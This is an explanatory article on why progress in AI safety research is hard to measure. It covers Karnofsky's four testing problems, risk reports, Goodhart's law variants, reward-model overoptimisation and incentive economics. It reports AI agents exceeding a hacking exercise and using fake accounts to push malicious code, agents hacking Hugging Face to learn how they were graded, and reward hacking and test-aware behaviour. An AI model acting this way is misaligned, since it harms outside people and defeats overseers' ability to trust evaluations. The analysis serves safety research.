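# Proxies for progress in AI safety research

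## Why progress in AI safety research is hard to measure

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what a system can do, safely or not. For example, a model that writes excellent software has strong capabilities, but if it hides flaws in that software against its developers' wishes, it also has an alignment problem, which its skill makes worse.

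People who fund AI safety research, hire for it or carry it out want to know whether it lowers the risk from advanced AI. They cannot observe this directly, so they use proxies, which are observable things that stand in for a hard-to-observe target. Examples include the number of papers a group publishes and a model's score on a safety test.

Proxies for progress in AI safety research are hard to check against outcomes, because the failures researchers care about most have mostly not happened. A university that uses exam results as a proxy when admitting students can compare the results with who graduated a few years later, and drop the exam if it predicted nothing. Measuring progress in AI safety also requires comparing the risk with what it would have been without the research, which nobody can observe.

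### Four reasons a passed test can mislead

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) gives four reasons why good test results might not mean that an AI system is safe. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts with car safety as an example of how research ought to go. Companies crash test cars, and the results give a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers try the cars on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a defect still gets through, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents, a recall and a redesign.

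Karnofsky thinks most capabilities research works this way too. For example, engineers can check that a system reliably turns speech into text before they build it into a product. Some safety properties, such as whether a system produces toxic language, can also be tested directly. It is harder to test whether a capable system would deceive or overpower people if it had the chance. Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, draws a similar contrast between alignment and fields with trusted metrics.

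Karnofsky named one difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France in a row while many rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout. An AI company could face the same problem if its coding models sometimes faked a website's loading times instead of making the site faster. If the company changed its training and its staff then found fewer fakes, the models might be cheating less. But the number of fakes found would also fall if the models hid them better, or became better at judging when someone would catch them and cheated only when nobody would.

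Experts can disagree about what an improvement in a model's behaviour measures, as happened in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test.

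Developers test AI systems while they can still modify them or shut them down, but Karnofsky worries about what the systems will do when developers no longer can. This is called the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who learns what his two flattering daughters think of him only after he has given them his kingdom. Even when good behaviour under testing is entirely real, it is only weak evidence of how a system will behave once developers lose control. Researchers cannot stage that situation for real without creating the danger, so they simulate it. Anthropic acknowledges on its alignment science blog that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. Its researchers chose their main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation, but they said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

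In 2022 the lab mice problem was perhaps the most pressing of the four. Karnofsky pointed out that existing systems were mostly too weak to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the ways he feared, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He thought such research was useful up to a point and expected the problem to be temporary. It has since eased a good deal. The Mythos 5 case is one example. In another, which *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes as the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

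Researchers can therefore study real examples of misbehaviour. But a model capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways can often recognise a test. This makes the Lance Armstrong problem (a model may be hiding misbehaviour rather than behaving safely) worse as the lab mice problem (weaker models may not show how stronger ones will behave) eases. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that awareness of testing may have weakened the alignment results Anthropic relied on in an earlier risk report.

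Karnofsky's remaining difficulty, the first contact problem, concerns AI far more capable than any human. Methods that work on human-level systems could fail on such AI, much as someone who has just learned the rules of chess cannot tell whether a grandmaster is losing on purpose. Using one AI to supervise another fails if the two can coordinate. Interpretability, which is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output, fails if a system can rearrange its own internals to mislead the people inspecting them. Researchers could miss these failures because the results could look just as reassuring after a method stopped working as they did before. Karnofsky did not claim to know that such AI is coming, and he distrusted high confidence in either direction.

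He closed with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that combines the four. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only an interview or work trial that the child designs. Some applicants want to help, some want to please, and some want to steal the money, but all of them have reason to do well in the interview.

These arguments are reasons to discount a passed safety test, but they barely weaken the evidence from a failed one. People learned something definite about Mythos 5 from its nine bad runs in 43, whereas all four of Karnofsky's questions would have remained open if there had been none. A safety test can therefore be good for finding problems but poor for certifying that they are gone, and measuring progress depends more on the second.

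### When nothing goes wrong

Outcomes, like test results, are hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same outcome. This is the attribution problem. For example, if AI causes no catastrophe for ten years, good safety work may have prevented one, the models may have been too weak to cause one, or people may have been lucky.

Years without a catastrophe can be weak evidence that safety research works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without the research, and that the research halves it if it works. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99.5 per cent if the research works and 99 per cent if it does not. The ratio is about 1.005, so ten such years would raise the odds that the research works by only about 5 per cent.

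Someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent a year learns more from quiet years. The probability of a quiet year is 0.90 if research halved the risk and 0.80 if it did nothing, and the ratio between the two compounds to about 3.2 over ten years. But that person may also have overestimated the danger. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 35 per cent if research halved a 20 per cent risk, and about 90 per cent if the risk was only ever 1 per cent and the research did nothing, so they are better evidence that the danger was small than that anyone reduced it.

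Anthropic's published risk assessments show the same difficulty in practice. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Safety research may well have advanced the whole time while capabilities advanced faster, so the higher rating doesn't show that the research went backwards.

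The argument behind the August rating depends heavily on Anthropic not having observed severe misalignment. The first of eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that the company uses to catch misbehaviour. If that claim is true, the lack of observed cases is strong evidence, because the company would probably have noticed severe misalignment. Otherwise, much of the rest of the argument is weaker too. Anthropic acknowledged in its list of limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger, and models might recognise evaluations more often, than it believes, and that the models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

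In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

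A "low" risk rating could mean that alignment training works or that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it matters a great deal which explanation is correct. Alignment training that works has some chance of carrying over to the next model, but weakness protects only until a stronger model arrives, which may be soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to show that models are too weak to be dangerous. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the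 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The October review is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. Nobody can rerun the year without the alignment training to see what would have happened. On a smaller scale, developers can train one model with a given technique and another without it, then compare how the two behave. This shows whether the technique changed the one behaviour being tested, but Karnofsky's four difficulties still apply to the result.

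Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. She proposes that companies and outside evaluators publish far more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views.

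### Describing a field and rewarding it

Until such evidence exists, people still have to choose whom to fund and hire. A grant-maker with forty applications and money for five cannot wait for the attribution problem to be solved. One who refuses to use proxies will end up relying on hunches, which are also proxies but which nobody else can inspect.

The proxies in use fall into roughly four kinds. Activity proxies count what the field produces or consumes, such as papers, researchers and dollars. Affiliation proxies are based on where someone works or trained. Reputation proxies are based on what other people think of a researcher or a piece of work, as expressed in citations, prizes or private recommendations. Test scores record how AI models perform on benchmarks meant to measure safety.

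How reliable a paper count is depends heavily on how people use it. Someone who counts safety papers to describe the field's growth may misread the count, but does not change the papers. Once a funder pays by the count, researchers have a reason to split one result into three papers and to put off slow projects that might yield nothing. The count then rises for reasons unrelated to risk. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people select or optimise for it. The same happens when jobs or credit depend on the count. A descriptive figure can also start to affect rewards without anyone intending it to. For example, a survey may rank organisations by output to give readers an overview, and a donor may then use the ranking to decide whom to fund.

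Benchmarks can drift in this way too. Running one after training only measures the model, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the score improves is rewarding the score, which could lead to the gaming that worries Cotra. Rewarding a proxy does not necessarily ruin it, however. If the only practical way to raise a score is to make the model safer, then training for a higher score also improves safety.

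A proxy for progress in AI safety research is informative to the extent that it would have come out differently if the research had failed to lower the risk. It has replaced the goal of lowering the risk when people keep using it to allocate money, jobs and credit without asking whether it is still informative.

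## How a proxy stops tracking its target

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises whenever a certain kind of bank deposit grows, and tries to slow spending by limiting those deposits. Banks can move the money into accounts outside the limit, and the deposits then stop predicting spending. More generally, Goodhart claimed that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

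The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social indicators such as school test scores, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more an indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's claim, because a test can stop measuring learning without pupils learning any less, whereas Campbell expected the teaching itself to suffer.

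The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, trace it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 was criticising the growth of auditing in higher education. Her wording is also the least cautious version, because it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote of a tendency.

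How much less useful a proxy becomes depends on why it stops tracking its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. Its model is a regulator who wants more of some goal, sees only a proxy for it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. A funder choosing among grant applications is in roughly this position. In regressional Goodhart, the applications with the highest scores owe part of those scores to luck. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores arise under unusual conditions, where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the funder does something that raises the proxy without raising the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the funder's reliance on the proxy to pursue their own goals.

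### Selecting for luck

Regressional Goodhart needs no bad behaviour and no change in the world. Suppose a funder's reviewers score each proposal, and the score P is the project's true value V plus some noise N, which depends on things like which reviewers happened to read it. Suppose also that V and N are independent and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected value of a project with score p is then:

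E[V | P = p] = p · var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

With normal distributions, the expected value of V rises linearly with the score P, and the slope is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P. Because the noise N is independent of V, the covariance is var(V) and the variance of P is var(V) + var(N).

If the noise has three times the variance of the value, the slope of expected value against score is one quarter. In units of the standard deviation of value, var(V) is 1, and the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A project two standard deviations above average on the proxy therefore has a score of 4 and an expected value of 4 × ¼ = 1, which is only one standard deviation above average. About one in eight projects with that score will have below-average value.

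Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four, because the funder still does better than by choosing at random. The main danger is expecting too much. As a remedy, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying each score by the slope before relying on it.

This correction changes which projects win only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one proposal scores 4 from reviewers whose scores have a noise variance of 3, and another scores 3 from more careful reviewers whose scores have a noise variance of 1. Their expected values are 1 and 1.5, so the funder should prefer the second proposal, despite its lower score. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change, and the funder can choose better only by getting better information.

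### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines proxies with heavy-tailed errors, which roughly means that extreme errors are uncommon but much more common than under a normal distribution. It too treats the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy enough tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold on the proxy score far enough brings the expected true value of whatever passes back down to the overall average, so picking only the highest scores becomes no better than picking at random.

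When a proxy's noise is normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from value and noise that are both fairly high, because one huge error is much less likely than two moderately large contributions. With heavy-tailed noise, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error, so it carries almost no information about value.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 proposals have the same noise as before, but ten also get an enormous boost unrelated to their value, perhaps because a reviewer misread a result or an applicant faked one. A funder who takes the top 100 gets projects that average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in value, but one who takes only the top ten gets the ten mistakes, whose expected value is average. Without the mistakes, the top ten would have averaged about 1.3. If the errors were truly heavy-tailed, they would have no maximum size,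 as they do here, and the funder could not exclude them by setting an even higher cutoff.

Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart in this sense removes the gain from selection but does not make things worse than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish these two outcomes in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and they prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

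It is unclear whether the theorem applies to AI safety research. Citation counts could easily contain a few enormous errors, since a paper can become famous for reasons unrelated to its worth. But the theorem also requires true value to have a lighter tail than the error. If a handful of projects produce most of the field's benefit, an extreme score may well indicate extreme value, and a funder who chases outliers is sensible.

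### Extremes, interventions and gaming

A funder might notice that among safety researchers who publish one to five papers a year, those who publish more tend to do better work. That pattern may not hold for somebody who publishes sixty. This failure at extreme values is called extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can arise. The true relationship may not be linear, so that a straight line fits well from one to five papers and badly beyond. Or a different process may produce the very high counts. Nobody writes sixty careful papers in a year, so a researcher with sixty is probably signing other people's work or publishing minor variations on one result.

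A better statistical model can help when the relationship between proxy and target bends, but it helps much less when the underlying process changes, because data about ordinary researchers don't show that change. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply, and only once selection becomes strong.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a funder tries to raise the proxy directly instead of using it to choose among groups. Suppose the best research groups also give the most conference talks, because they have more results to talk about. If a funder pays every group to give more talks, the number of talks will rise, but the research will not improve, and the number of talks will no longer show which groups are good.

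A proxy can also become less informative while the target improves. Clear writers may produce both better proposals and better papers, so a funder could reasonably offer all its applicants a writing course. If the course works, the papers improve, but applicants differ less in writing skill. Since that skill was part of what linked proposals to papers, a good proposal now predicts a good paper less well. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about teaching pupils general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two different tests less correlated without necessarily leaving the pupils worse off.

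John and colleagues illustrate adversarial Goodhart with a case from Hanoi in 1902 instead of the standard story about a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which may never have happened. French officials who feared plague paid for each dead rat, then switched to paying for tails when the corpses piled up. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Live rats without tails then appeared, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

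A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its recent articles receive, and universities often use it to judge the people who publish there. John and colleagues discuss a commentary by Watve, who points out that authors and journals both gain when the impact factor rises. Funding agencies may gain too, since their grants then appear to have had more impact. Watve calls this proxy complementarity. It leaves nobody in the system with a reason to object, though people tend to assume that somebody has one.

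Manheim and Garrabrant point out that people can game a proxy without being offered a reward, as long as they know somebody else will select on it. For instance, a researcher who mainly wants to work on a fashionable topic can look through a dozen project ideas and submit the one whose relevance to safety is easiest to overstate. Every sentence in the proposal may be true, but the funder's selection still serves the researcher's goal.

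### Experiments with trained models

Machine-learning researchers can study proxies experimentally because they can choose both the proxy and the target. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The reward is usually a proxy for what the developers want. Kwa and colleagues mention a well-known case from 2016, in which a system learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking.

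*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard when a system can mix its behaviours in any proportion. A proxy can meet it only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every mixture the same score.

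A proxy that ranks activities correctly can still mislead when a researcher mixes them. Suppose a year of new experiments is worth 3 units, a year of repeating other people's experiments is worth 2, and a year of teaching is worth 1, while a proxy awards them 3, 1 and 0. The order is right, so a researcher who had to pick just one activity could not raise the proxy by picking a less valuable one. But a researcher who goes from full-time replication to 40 per cent new experiments and 60 per cent teaching raises the proxy from 1 to 1.2, while the true value falls from 2 to 1.8. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist if the system can choose only from a finite set of policies.

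Their definition is strict, because one possible bad trade makes a proxy hackable even if nobody would ever make it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a looser one. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. This version is easier to satisfy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a proxy corrected by the paper's method is not hackable. The looser definition is also more useful to a funder, because it separates harmful proxies from merely imperfect ones. A paper count would fail the test if paying researchers by it led to worse research than they would have done anyway.

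Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. A large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

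The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in gold score since the start of training. The distance d measures how far training has moved the model, and is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. A developer who could see only the proxy score could not tell that training had passed the peak.

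Later work broadly supports the rise and fall but leaves the exact formula less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The original formula fitted these results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The study also tried correcting for length, since models often learn that longer answers score better. The correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that fixing one known flaw in a proxy can leave the underlying problem in place.

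Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The new formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. How hard developers can safely optimise against a proxy therefore depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on.

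Developers usually try to stay on the safe side of the peak by penalising distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the reward model makes heavy-tailed errors, because a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original and becoming no more useful. They also checked two open reward models for such errors. The scores looked mostly light-tailed in samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts, which is mildly reassuring. However, both models were small by current standards, and the theorems showing that light-tailed errors lead to good results assume that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true of real reward models.

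Gao and colleagues warned that the models they studied were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and that their curves might not hold for models that could. That limitation matters more now than it did in 2022, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face shows.

### From trained models to research communities

In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John and colleagues argue that trained models and human institutions go wrong through the same mechanism, which they call proxy failure. It can occur only when something rewards or selects people, animals or behaviours according to a proxy, and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others.

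Paper counts can stop tracking progress in AI safety research when funders pay by them. Careful experiments may add to both the count and knowledge, but splitting results across several papers adds only to the count, and checking a colleague's code may add only to knowledge. Paying this way therefore rewards splitting results as much as careful experiments, and it draws time away from checking code.

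According to John and colleagues, a proxy can stop tracking its target without anyone intending it. For example, some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns must race to reach one, and speed serves as a proxy for health. The newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, so a less healthy one with good forearms can beat a healthier one. John and colleagues also regard Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms as versions of their own. On their account, regressional and extremal Goodhart are mistaken inferences that do damage once somebody acts on them, and causal and adversarial Goodhart differ only in who acts.

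The case for a single mechanism rests on wide-ranging parallels, and nobody has really tested it. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal model and that their hypothesis about complexity still needs rigorous testing. They claim only that there is a pressure towards failure, which other forces may counteract, so a proxy that stays accurate for decades does not contradict this claim. The theory is therefore useful as a checklist for designing a proxy, but poor for predicting whether a particular proxy will fail.

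Several commentaries questioned what should count as failure. Nonacs argued that some of the examples stop being failures once one identifies the right goal, and Pernu remarked that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that a proxy always fails or succeeds relative to a stated goal. The reply is fair, and it means that a journal's impact factor may work well for the publisher's profits while failing the people who use it to find good research.

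Other commentators described proxies that were bad from the start. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing open failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it, from closed failure, in which optimising makes it worse. Relying more heavily on a proxy may help in open failure but will usually do harm in closed failure. Funders may find it hard to tell the two apart. Higgins and colleagues, for example, observed that psychologists often use tests without good evidence of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. This could be because the mind is hard to measure, or because competition to publish leads researchers to report easy scores instead of doing the slow work of checking them.

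Some findings about trained models carry over to people better than others. The regression formula applies to any choice based on a noisy score, as long as the assumptions roughly hold. The heavy-tail theorem is equally general, but applying it requires knowing how the errors are distributed. The argument about mixtures also applies, because researchers divide their time, but it shows only that a harmful trade exists, not that anyone will make it. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted is the hardest to transfer. A research community might well improve and then decline as the pressure on a proxy grows, but no one has measured α, β or d for a community, and no gold score exists for research that lowers the risk from advanced AI.

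People generally optimise less hard than a training run does. A funder who picks five applications out of forty applies modest pressure, and most researchers care about their subject as well as their publication record. Weak rewards also help. Economists who study incentive contracts find that an employer should tie less pay to a measure that workers can distort. But a community can drift without anyone trying to game a measure. If groups that cut corners publish more, they will win more grants and train more students, and their habits will spread.

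People are also better at exploiting a proxy than the models of 2022 were. In another commentary, Moldoveanu argued that people judged by a proxy usually understand the task better than the people who set the proxy, because they see more of the task and spend more time thinking about it. This seems likely in AI safety, where a grant-maker may have a few hours to assess work that took a specialist a year.

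The biggest difference is that scientists help choose their proxies and can defend them, whereas the language model in the experiments could not change the reward model that researchers had fixed. Scientists sit on the panels that decide what counts as good science. This can be an advantage, since they can notice that a proxy has gone wrong and change it. Browning and Veit described how animal welfare researchers who had relied on stress hormones added other measures after realizing that the hormones missed animals' positive experiences. But the people with the most influence over a proxy are often those who did well by it, and they may sincerely have come to equate a high score with good work, a confusion known as surrogation.

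John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where the users of a proxy face no consequences when it fails. A company whose sales targets drift too far from profit will lose money, and may go bankrupt if it doesn't change them. A funder of AI safety research can keep using a bad proxy for years without a similar penalty, because the failures that would expose the mistake have mostly not happened.

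## How people come to treat the measure as the goal

A measure can change what people do without changing what they want. Suppose a safety lab starts paying its researchers for each paper they publish. One researcher stops checking colleagues' code, because checking earns nothing, but still thinks it matters and would go back to it if the lab changed the pay scheme. Another comes to believe that a year with six papers was a good year for safety, whatever the papers contained. A new pay scheme may have little effect on the second researcher, who no longer sees a problem.

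Economists have mostly studied the change in effort. The change in belief has attracted accounting researchers, sociologists and philosophers.

### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities are one example. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Publications are easy to document and impress other employers, whereas good teaching is hard to prove and does less to help a professor change jobs.

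An American insurance company tried to reward its staff for paying surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but often kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" An AI company could make the same mistake by using complaints to measure how well a filter blocks dangerous requests. Users complain when the filter blocks something harmless, but those who get a dangerous answer have no reason to.

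Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple numerical standards, and some parts of a job are easier to see than others. Sometimes the people in charge are getting what they want, despite what they claim to want. And sometimes they put fairness or another moral aim ahead of efficiency. Kerr advises managers to first find out which behaviour they currently reward, and expects the answer to surprise them. Some people will do good work without reward, but Kerr thinks an employer who gets such work is just lucky.

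Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can help them do it. A safety lab might pay for papers while urging its staff to do work they can never publish, because it needs both. This is a fair objection to calling every mismatch between rewards and goals a folly, but it doesn't help a lab that never intended the mismatch.

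Kerr collected failures, so the article cannot show how often reward schemes fail, and some do succeed. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens. Output rose when the firm switched from salaries to payment per windscreen, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster workers. Gibbons treats this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor. The economists James Brickley and Jerold Zimmerman found more mixed results at the University of Rochester's business school, which changed its evaluations and rewards in the early 1990s to encourage better teaching. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell.

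### When flat pay works better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should not reward a measurable task at all. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

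Their simplest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and care, because both are equally tiring. A job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner.

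With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to refuse the homeowner's preferred division of the hours. But any bonus for speed, however small, means an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts every hour into speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed fails too, because the contractor then spends no time on it and works fewer hours overall. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

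In reality a tiny bonus rarely makes people abandon half their job. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, for a case with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure. If the worker is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate on the measurable one is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as the worker does more measured work, and C₂₂ is how quickly it becomes more burdensome as the worker does more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

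For example, suppose that an extra hour of writing papers is worth 2 units to a safety lab and displaces half an hour of checking code, which is worth 6 units an hour. The best bonus is 2 − 6 × ½ = −1, so the lab should discourage extra writing even though it is useful. If writing papers instead made it easier to check code, the ½ would be replaced by a negative number, and the lab should pay a larger bonus than the writing alone would justify.

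Fast-food chains provide some real-world support for Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they have a strong incentive to sell. Managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees will look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern could also have other causes.

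Employers can also change how they divide work into jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and tie more pay to results in the first job. A safety lab could pay an engineer a bonus for keeping its computers running and pay a fixed salary to the person who looks for flaws in its research. This keeps the bonus from drawing effort away from finding flaws, but somebody still has to judge whether the second person does that work well.

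The case for flat pay depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward. That seems more plausible in AI safety research than in many jobs, because many researchers chose the field out of concern about the risks of AI. But flat pay doesn't help a grant-maker decide whom to fund.

### How much a badly weighted measure can achieve

If people would do very little without a reward, it can be worth paying them based on even a poor measure. George Baker developed a model of how much this can achieve, and Gibbons sets out a simple version in which doing more of one activity doesn't make the other harder for the worker.

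Suppose a researcher can spend effort a on quick papers and effort b on careful replications of earlier experiments. This work is worth a + 3b to the employer, who can measure only 3a + b, which gives quick papers three times the weight of replications instead of the reverse. The burden of this effort on the researcher is (a² + b²)/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The employer pays a bonus of k for each unit of the measure, and the researcher is indifferent to risk.

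The researcher chooses a and b to maximise k(3a + b) − (a² + b²)/2. An extra unit of a earns 3k and costs a, so the researcher stops at a = 3k. By the same reasoning, b = k. The value produced is 3k + 3k = 6k and the effort costs (9k² + k²)/2 = 5k². The surplus, the value minus the cost of effort, is therefore 6k − 5k², which is largest when k = 0.6.

| Payment | Quick papers (a) | Replications (b) | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
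|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| k = 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| k = 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |
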